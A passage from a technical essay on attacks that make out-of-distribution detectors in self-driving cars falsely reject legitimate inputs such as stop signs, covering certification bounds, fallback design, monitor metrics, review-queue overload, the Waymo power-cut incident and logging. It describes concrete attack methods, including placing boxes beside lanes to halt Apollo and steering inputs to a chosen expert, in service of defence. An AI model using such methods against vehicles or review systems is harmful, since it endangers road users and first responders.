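A car cannot compute this certificate on the road, because it has only an image of the altered sign and the proof starts from the unaltered one. The certificate is suited to testing, where processing 2,300 copies per image is practical. The share of held-out legitimate images without a certificate is an upper limit on the false-rejection rate under attack, and the share that the best attack gets rejected is a lower limit. If PGD gets 20% of images rejected and the tester can certify 60%, the true rate is between 20% and 40%.

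95% confidence per image is rather weak when there are many images, since up to 5% of the certificates could be wrong. Chiang and colleagues used 99.999%. That level would take about 770 copies in the example at 1/255.

The same bound can help set the threshold τ. For each held-out image, the lowest of 770 noisy scores is almost certainly lower than the median score of any version altered by up to 1/255. If engineers set τ at the fifth percentile of these lowest scores, the detector should accept at least about 95% of new legitimate images even under such attacks, provided that the images resemble the held-out ones and the detector draws enough noisy copies in service. It would also accept more OOD inputs, and engineers should measure how many before adopting this threshold. Robust conformal prediction, a branch of statistics that gives guarantees on error rates for altered inputs, uses thresholds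 of this kind.

In the original application, Chiang and colleagues smoothed the object detector YOLOv3 using 2,000 copies of each image with noise of 0.25. Even without an attack, this lowered its average precision, a measure that combines missed and false detections, from 48.66% to 31.93%. For changes with a length of up to 0.36, they could guarantee an average precision of only 4.21%. This guarantee probably greatly understated performance under attack, since an actual attack reduced the share of objects found by only 1.1%.

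They also put a denoiser, a network that removes most of the noise, in front of YOLOv3. Without it, average precision on clean images was about 20 points lower. The proof still holds because it treats the denoiser as part of the network. Adding one to a smoothed OOD detector seems worth trying, since it might allow noise of 0.25 with less loss of performance.

### Which error existing certified detectors rule out

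Some OOD detectors come with certificates, but most of these certificates rule out false acceptance. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) uses interval bound propagation, which replaces each pixel value with the range an attacker could give it and calculates the range of every later value in the network. For example, if a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, then 2a − b lies between 0.5 and 1.1. The result is an upper limit on the confidence for any allowed change.

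Their training method, GOOD, lowers this upper bound on confidence for outliers. For a photograph of a chimpanzee, it guarantees that a CIFAR-10 classifier stays below 22.7% confidence after any change of up to 0.01 per pixel value. A legitimate input, such as a stop sign, needs a lower bound instead to guarantee that it stays accepted. The training can also cause false rejections, because some outliers resemble legitimate images, and forcing down the confidence on all outliers also lowers it on a significant part of the legitimate data. For CIFAR-10, Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore recommend enforcing the upper bound only on the easier outliers.

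Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, avoid most of the loss in accuracy by adding a separate certified network, which estimates the probability d(x) that an image is in-distribution. The final probability of class i is

pᵢ(x) · d(x) + (1 − d(x))/K

When d(x) is low, every class ends up with a probability near 1/K, whatever the classifier outputs. Meinke and colleagues say they do not consider attacks on legitimate images because robustness on such images usually lowers accuracy, and because some altered images are so atypical that they arguably count as OOD. The loss of accuracy is a real drawback, but the second reason depends on the disputed definition of OOD.

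Their design gives an attacker a second way to cause false rejections, which is to lower d(x). Suppose the classifier is 99% confident in "stop" among ten classes. If the attacker lowers d(x) from 1 to 0.5, the final confidence drops to 54.5% without any change in the classifier's output. It is unknown how easy this would be. Interval bounds also give a lower bound on d(x), so one could train d(x) to stay high around legitimate images as well and use it alone as the score. That would give certificates against both false acceptance and false rejection, but would probably worsen detection on clean data.

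DISTRO, from *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023), puts a diffusion model in front of this classifier as a denoiser. It certifies the labels of legitimate images much more often than its predecessor. With noise of 0.12, the share of CIFAR-10 images with a correct and certified label rises from 33.92% to 82.77%, counting every image with a proof for some change, however small. But the proof only guarantees that the label's smoothed probability stays above 50%, so a detector with a threshold of 90% could still reject the image. The smoothed probability would have to start at 99.9% to be guaranteed to stay above 90% after a change of 1/255.

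Franco and colleagues also prove that a smoothed confidence of p cannot rise above p + √(2/π) · Φ⁻¹(p) within the certified distance. This ceiling exceeds 100% once p is above about 66%, and the theorem does not apply when p is 50% or below. In their evaluation, images without a certificate get a score of 0, which makes the detector look better when those images are OOD. Legitimate images get their ceiling as a score, although a false-rejection attack would push the score down, so the resulting "guaranteed" AUROC is not evidence about false rejection.

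At least one published certificate covers the acceptance of legitimate images. *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues, 2020) studied four Dirichlet-based models, which output a distribution over possible class probabilities and so can represent high uncertainty about an unfamiliar image. Their smoothed detector accepts an image when a majority of its noisy copies pass. This happens exactly when the median passes, so the certificate is the same as the one derived above.

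The results below use CIFAR-10 as legitimate data, photographs of house numbers as OOD data and noise of 0.1. The lengths are averages over the certified images.

| Model and training | Legitimate images certified as accepted | Average length | OOD images certified as rejected | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriorNet, standard | 83.2% | 0.26 | 3.7% | 0.10 |
| PostNet, standard | 23.6% | 0.17 | 99.3% | 0.23 |
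| EvNet, standard | 53.2% | 0.15 | 54.9% | 0.11 |
| PostNet, trained with noise | 63.3% | 0.26 | 93.4% | 0.26 |
| DDNet, trained with noise | 68.6% | 0.26 | 86.3% | 0.16 |

If the pixels run from 0 to 1, an average length of 0.26 is more than the 0.217 needed to change every value by one brightness step. So proofs at this budget are possible for many images. PriorNet's 83.2% is no achievement, however, because the model accepts nearly everything. With noise of 0.5, it certifies all legitimate images and no OOD images. A certified acceptance rate means little without the rate for OOD images.

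Training with noisy images gave the best balance, except for PriorNet, but about a third of legitimate images still had no certificate. Kopetzki and colleagues set each threshold to classify as many images as possible correctly, not to accept 95% of legitimate ones. A lower threshold would let PostNet or DDNet certify more legitimate images, and both do well enough on OOD images to allow a somewhat lower one.

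## Designing what happens after a rejection

None of the defences above removes false rejections entirely, so the fallback has to be acceptable even when an attacker triggers it. Engineers usually design fallbacks for rare accidents such as heavy rain or a failing camera. An attacker can trigger the same response where and when they choose, perhaps many times a day.

Yuhas and Easwaran point out that a system that correctly recognises an OOD input must still respond in some way, even if it only carries on as before while another model processes the input again. The table compares the main options for a car approaching a sign or a pedestrian.

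| Fallback | What a false-rejection attack gains | What limits the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the input | The car misses the sign or pedestrian | Only another component that detects the same object |
| Keep the last trusted estimate | The car acts on old information | An expiry time; for a sign, one early accepted frame |
| Consult another sensor or a map | A miss wherever the second source also fails | The attacker has to find such a place or mislead both sources |
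| Slow down | Delay and some risk of a rear-end collision | Each rejection costs little |
| Ask a person | Delay, also for every other vehicle in the queue | Spare staff; one answer that serves many vehicles |
| Stop | A blocked road or a rear-end collision | A rule that lets the car move again |

Keeping the last estimate works for objects that do not move, such as the signs that some commercial cars seem to remember. A pedestrian's position soon goes out of date, because in one second a person can walk 1.4 metres and a car at 50 km/h covers 14 metres.

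Slowing down is rarely enough alone, but it gives the other options more time to work. A vehicle covers the last 60 metres before a junction in 4.3 seconds at 50 km/h and 7.2 seconds at 30 km/h.

### A stop sign that the detector rejects

A safer design for the stop sign combines several of these options. It treats a rejected detection as a "possible sign" instead of discarding it:

1. The object-detection network finds a sign, and the OOD detector rejects the image. The software stores the sign's position, the classifier's label and the score.
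2. The car eases off so that it can still stop comfortably. From 50 km/h, at a deceleration of 3 m/s², it needs about 32 metres. If it found the sign 80 metres away, it has at least 3.4 seconds before it must start braking.
3. The software looks up the position on its map. If the map has a stop sign there, the car stops.
4. If the map has none, the software checks evidence that does not depend on the sign's colours, such as an octagonal outline in the data from a laser scanner, or a stop line on the road. If it finds either, the car stops.
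5. If it finds neither, the car crosses the junction slowly, gives way to other traffic and reports the location for a map check.

In this design, a rejection cancels a stop only if neither the map nor the other evidence shows the sign, and even then the car crosses the junction slowly. The second source has to fail for different reasons than the first. A second camera would capture the same sticker, and a similar network processing its image might well reject it too.

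The design is weakest where a sign is missing from the map, such as a temporary sign at roadworks. An attacker can look for such a sign, so the map's average accuracy overstates the protection. Steps 4 and 5 are meant for this case. The design also lets an attacker slow cars almost anywhere, which is a nuisance but much less dangerous than a missed stop.

### Measuring what a monitor adds

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures that take the fallback into account. They start from two quantities. The safety return R_S adds up how safe the system is from the next moment to the end of the run, and the mission return R_M does the same for progress on its task. Let f be the perception model, m the monitor that can overrule it, and f* a perfect model. Over n test inputs xᵢ, the measures are

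Safety gain: SG = (1/n) Σᵢ [R_S(f with m, xᵢ) − R_S(f, xᵢ)]

Residual hazard: RH = (1/n) Σᵢ [R_S(f*, xᵢ) − R_S(f with m, xᵢ)]

Availability cost: AC = (1/n) Σᵢ [R_M(f, xᵢ) − R_M(f with m, xᵢ)]

The safety gain is the hazard of the model without a monitor minus the residual hazard with one. It is negative if the monitor increases the hazard, which can happen.

Guerin and colleagues applied the measures to a simulated car that brakes for a pedestrian who steps out between parked cars. The monitor checks the contrast of each image and looks for implausible detections, such as a bounding box that suddenly appears in front of the car. If it finds any anomaly, the car stops. They ran the scenario 53 times with twelve kinds of image fault, including smoke, rain and sun flare, and scored the monitor in two ways.

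| Scoring method | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors of the detection network, frame by frame | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time in the simulation | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

In the simulation, the monitor prevented only about four out of eight accidents. It also reduced driving time by 80 percentage points, so the average car drove for at most 44 of the 220 frames in each run. Judged frame by frame, though, the monitor seems to remove three quarters of the hazard with little downside.

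False alarms have a much larger effect in the simulation than in the frame-by-frame score because one alarm ends the run. The score counts only the frame with the false alarm, while the simulation also counts all the frames that follow. An attacker who can cause one rejection early in a run would therefore cause nearly all of the possible loss. The simulated car never starts again, which overstates the loss for a system that can recover, but it also stops instantly, which overstates the safety gain.

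A second case shows how wrong rejections can directly reduce safety. A drone in an emergency picks a landing zone, and a monitor rejects zones that seem to contain roads or buildings. If no zone is left, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when scored by whether it caught unsafe zones, but about a third (0.108 of 0.320) when scored by where the drone would land. Guerin and colleagues found that the safety gain could be negative when the monitor rejected good zones.

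They did not test deliberate false rejections, but the formulas need little change to cover them. The tester runs a false-rejection attack on each legitimate input xᵢ and puts the altered input xᵢ′ into every term that contains f. The term for f* stays the same because the right response to a readable stop sign does not change. Safety and availability need separate attacks because a false rejection harms safety at a junction with a stop sign and availability on a clear road. To judge whether the monitor is worth having, the tester should also attack the label in the system without a monitor, as an attacker would.

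The next table applies this to the stop sign, using invented figures. The classifier labels 98% of stop signs correctly, with or without the attack. The detector rejects 1% of clean signs and 90% of attacked ones, independently of the label. The map contains 95% of stop signs and wrongly shows a stop sign in place of 1% of other signs. The safety return is 1 if the car stops at a stop sign and 0 otherwise. The availability cost is the extra share of other signs at which the car stops needlessly.

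| After a rejection | SG, no attack | SG, attack | RH, attack | AC, no attack | AC, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discard the sign | −0.010 | −0.882 | 0.902 | 0 | 0 |
| Stop the car | 0.000 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.900 |
| Follow the map | 0.000 | −0.027 | 0.047 | 0.000 | 0.009 |

Without an attack the three designs look almost the same. Under attack, following the map avoids most of the damage in both directions. At a stop sign missing from the map, however, its safety gain is −0.882, exactly as if the car had discarded the sign. (The table includes only real signs, so it leaves out the benefit of rejecting a mailbox that the classifier has labelled as a sign.)

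### How an attacker can exploit caution

Attackers may be able to exploit a system that stops for safety when it is unsure. Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Too Afraid to Drive*, looked for ways to make a self-driving car stop when it has no good reason to. Their attacker can only add ordinary objects to the scene, such as cardboard boxes or parked bikes, and can't touch the car's software or sensors.

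One of their examples comes from Apollo, an open-source driving system. To decide whether a lane is free, Apollo 5.0 keeps a margin of 0.4 metres from every stationary obstacle, including obstacles outside the lane. In a lane 2.7 metres wide, a box just outside each edge leaves

2.7 − 2 × 0.4 = 1.9 metres

Apollo's default car width is 2.11 metres, so the software treats an empty lane as blocked. On a single-lane road, the car stops permanently. By the same calculation, the boxes have to be within about 10 cm of the lane's edges. They can be staggered, by up to 5 metres along the road in the newer version that Wan and colleagues examined.

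Wan and colleagues built a search tool, PlanFuzz, and ran it on three planning programs from Apollo and Autoware, another open-source system. It found nine such weaknesses. Seven can make the car stop permanently, one can keep it from reaching its destination in another way, and one causes an emergency stop. The team reproduced three attacks using simulation and sensor recordings from real vehicles.

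The study shows that an attacker can exploit a cautious response without any error in perception. The weakness is in the planning software, which receives correct information about the boxes. The study doesn't involve an OOD detector, but a false rejection gives an attacker another way to trigger the same kind of response.

The method behind PlanFuzz would also be useful for testing a fallback. Wan and colleagues defined excessive stops with rules that combine a driving situation, limits on the added objects and the behaviour the car should maintain. For example, if every added object is stationary and outside the lane, a car following that lane must not stop. A team could write similar rules for rejections, such as "a rejected object beside the road must not keep the car stopped for more than ten seconds", and search for violations.

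### Human review as a queue

A person who looks at an altered stop sign will usually recognise it at once, so asking for human help protects well against a single false rejection. But people can review only a limited number of rejected inputs.

Suppose that 1,000 vehicles each ask for help once an hour and that each answer takes a person one minute. Answering them all takes 1,000 minutes of work an hour, which fully occupies about 17 people. Ten times as many requests would occupy about 167.

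Seventeen people are too few even on a normal day, because requests arrive unevenly. With random arrivals and answer times that vary around one minute, the Erlang C queueing formula gives an average wait of 2.7 minutes with 17 people and about 6 seconds with 20. A small reserve therefore makes waits much shorter, as long as demand stays normal.

It does not help against a tenfold surge. Twenty people can answer 20 requests a minute, while 1,000 moving vehicles would send about 167. About 700 vehicles would be stopped after the first ten minutes. Waiting vehicles cannot send more requests, so the queue levels off once about 860 vehicles are waiting and 120 are still driving. The average wait is then 43 minutes.

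An attacker would need roughly 9,000 additional rejections an hour to cause such a surge. If 30 vehicles from the fleet pass each altered sign in an hour, the attacker would have to put stickers on about 300 signs. A fault or an attack that affects many vehicles at once, for instance through a shared software update, seems a more plausible cause. A local attacker can still do harm by stopping a few vehicles at one busy junction.

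The best evidence on request surges comes from a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, although it was neither an attack nor a test of an OOD detector. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its robotaxis treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes ask a person for confirmation. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and so many requests at once created a backlog. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment and acknowledged that they needed refining for its current scale.

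Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission in a filing that requests began to rise well above normal at about 5 pm, five hours after the first signals failed, and that it suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its vehicles spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, not all of them at dark signals. More than 96% of these stops ended with the vehicle driving on by itself.

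The effects spread beyond the queue. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that stalled Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on the way to two fires. (It also says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, which seems to confuse stops with vehicles.) Waymo's hotline for first responders was overloaded too. City staff called it 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

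Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the event was an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. That seems right, and it means a better detector alone would not have prevented it. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff may therefore have to free certain vehicles first, which a first-come, first-served queue does not allow.

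It is hard to say how close other fleets are to this limit. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty for 3,000 vehicles. If each request took one minute, they could handle at most 1.4 requests per vehicle per hour, but the actual request rate is not public. According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), seven companies answered a US senator's questions about remote assistance, but none disclosed how often their remote assistants intervene.

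Reusing answers can limit a surge in requests. If a reviewer confirms that a rejected object is a valid stop sign, the software can pass the answer to every vehicle that approaches it, so that one request replaces 30 an hour. Waymo now similarly marks regions with a power cut so that its cars send fewer requests there. Such a mark should depend partly on evidence from outside the fleet, such as the utility's outage report. Otherwise, an attacker who causes enough requests could get the check relaxed.

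### Attacks that force a model to defer

Researchers have also studied attacks on the decision to pass an input to an expert. In learning to defer, a component called the rejector sends each input to the model or to one of several experts, whichever it predicts will do best. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, altered inputs slightly to change that choice. One of their attacks sends the input to any unsuitable expert, and the other sends it to an expert the attacker has picked. They suggest an attacker might use the second to send cases to an expert who earns a fee per case and shares it with the attacker.

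The damage depends heavily on which expert receives the extra inputs. In a test on CIFAR-100 with three simulated experts, the first attack cut accuracy from 72.8% to 17.2%. Accuracy fell to 13.4% when the attacker steered inputs to the weakest expert, but only to 54.4% or 45.4% when the attacker steered them to one of the two stronger experts.

The SARD defence penalises the rejector during training if a small change to the input can shift the gaps between the experts' scores. With SARD, accuracy was 49.8% under the first attack and 64.8% when the attacker aimed at the weakest expert. Accuracy on clean images fell from 72.8% to 67.0%.

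Montreuil and colleagues write that such attacks can overwhelm the experts, but they measured accuracy, not workload, and their simulated experts never get tired or fall behind. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou and Wynn (2026) address fatigue, which makes people less reliable over time, with a rejector that takes each expert's recent results into account. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) makes the penalty for asking an expert depend on how busy the experts are.

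Both ideas make sense in normal operation, but an attacker could exploit them. If a system asks for review less often when reviewers are busy or tired, an attacker can first fill the queue with false rejections and then send the input that a reviewer would have caught. A system that cannot get an answer from a reviewer should therefore use a cautious default rather than the model's original label.

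### What to record in operation

Each rejection record should include the time and place, the vehicle or account that supplied the input, the classifier's label, the score, the software version, the fallback used and how long it lasted. Operators should also keep the image, because a single rejected stop sign will not show up in any average.

The overall rejection rate is of limited use for spotting an attack. Rates by place, class and source are more informative.

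| Pattern | Harmless explanation | Possible attack |
|---|---|---|
| Many vehicles reject one sign but accept its neighbours | Dirt, fading or a branch in front of it | Someone has altered the sign |
| One vehicle rejects signs of every kind | A dirty or misaligned camera | Someone has access to its camera feed |
| The whole fleet starts to reject one class | A software update or a new sign design | Someone has tampered with the shared model |
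| One account sends many inputs that the detector rejects | An unusual camera | Someone is testing the detector or filling the review queue |
| Many scores lie just below the threshold | A threshold that is slightly too high | A search that ends as soon as it succeeds |

Suppose the detector normally rejects 1% of signs and 40 vehicles pass a certain sign each day. If rejections were independent, five or more in a day would occur by chance about once in 20,000 sign-days. A fleet that watches 10,000 signs and raises an alert at five rejections would therefore get a chance alert roughly every two days, which a small team could check. In practice, alerts would be more frequent, since low sun or rain affects many vehicles at the same sign.

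The map provides an easy way to estimate false rejections. If the detector rejects an image at a place where the map has a sign, and other vehicles have recently accepted that sign, the rejection was probably false. People still need to check a sample. Waymo similarly argues that only an expert's review can establish with certainty whether one of its stopped vehicles needed the help it received.

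Operators also have to act on alerts quickly. In the power cut, 55 minutes passed between the rise in requests and the suspension of service. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. If an alert points to false rejections, operators should rule out an attack before they lower the threshold, because an attacker may want them to lower it.

### What rules and standards cover

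California regulates the effects of needless stops by autonomous vehicles more directly than their causes. The state's utilities commission defines a "stoppage event" as a stop of 120 seconds or more in which the vehicle cannot proceed without outside help. The count of these events includes stops after a false rejection but does not separate them from other stops, and it leaves out any that a remote assistant resolves within two minutes. A company could therefore report few stoppages even if its detector is easy to trigger.

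State law also sets duties towards first responders, including rules for keeping vehicles away from emergency scenes. At a city hearing on the power cut, supervisor Bilal Mahmood contrasted the 30 seconds he said the law requires with the 50 minutes officials had described. A team designing a fallback therefore has reason to test the hotline under the same surge as the review queue.

International standards divide the problem between safety and cybersecurity. ISO 26262, the main standard for functional safety in cars, treats risk as a combination of severity and probability, and Yuhas and Easwaran build on that idea. ISO 21448, which SMIRK's safety case follows, excludes deliberate attacks. Those fall under ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles. Safety and cybersecurity teams could easily each assume that the other is handling a sticker on a stop sign,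 because it is an attack but does not break into any electronics.

A practical solution is to list false rejection twice in the hazard analysis, once as an accident and once as an attack. Analysts can use a probability measured in ordinary driving for the accident entry. For the attack entry, they should assume that someone has already altered the sign and work out what the car does next.
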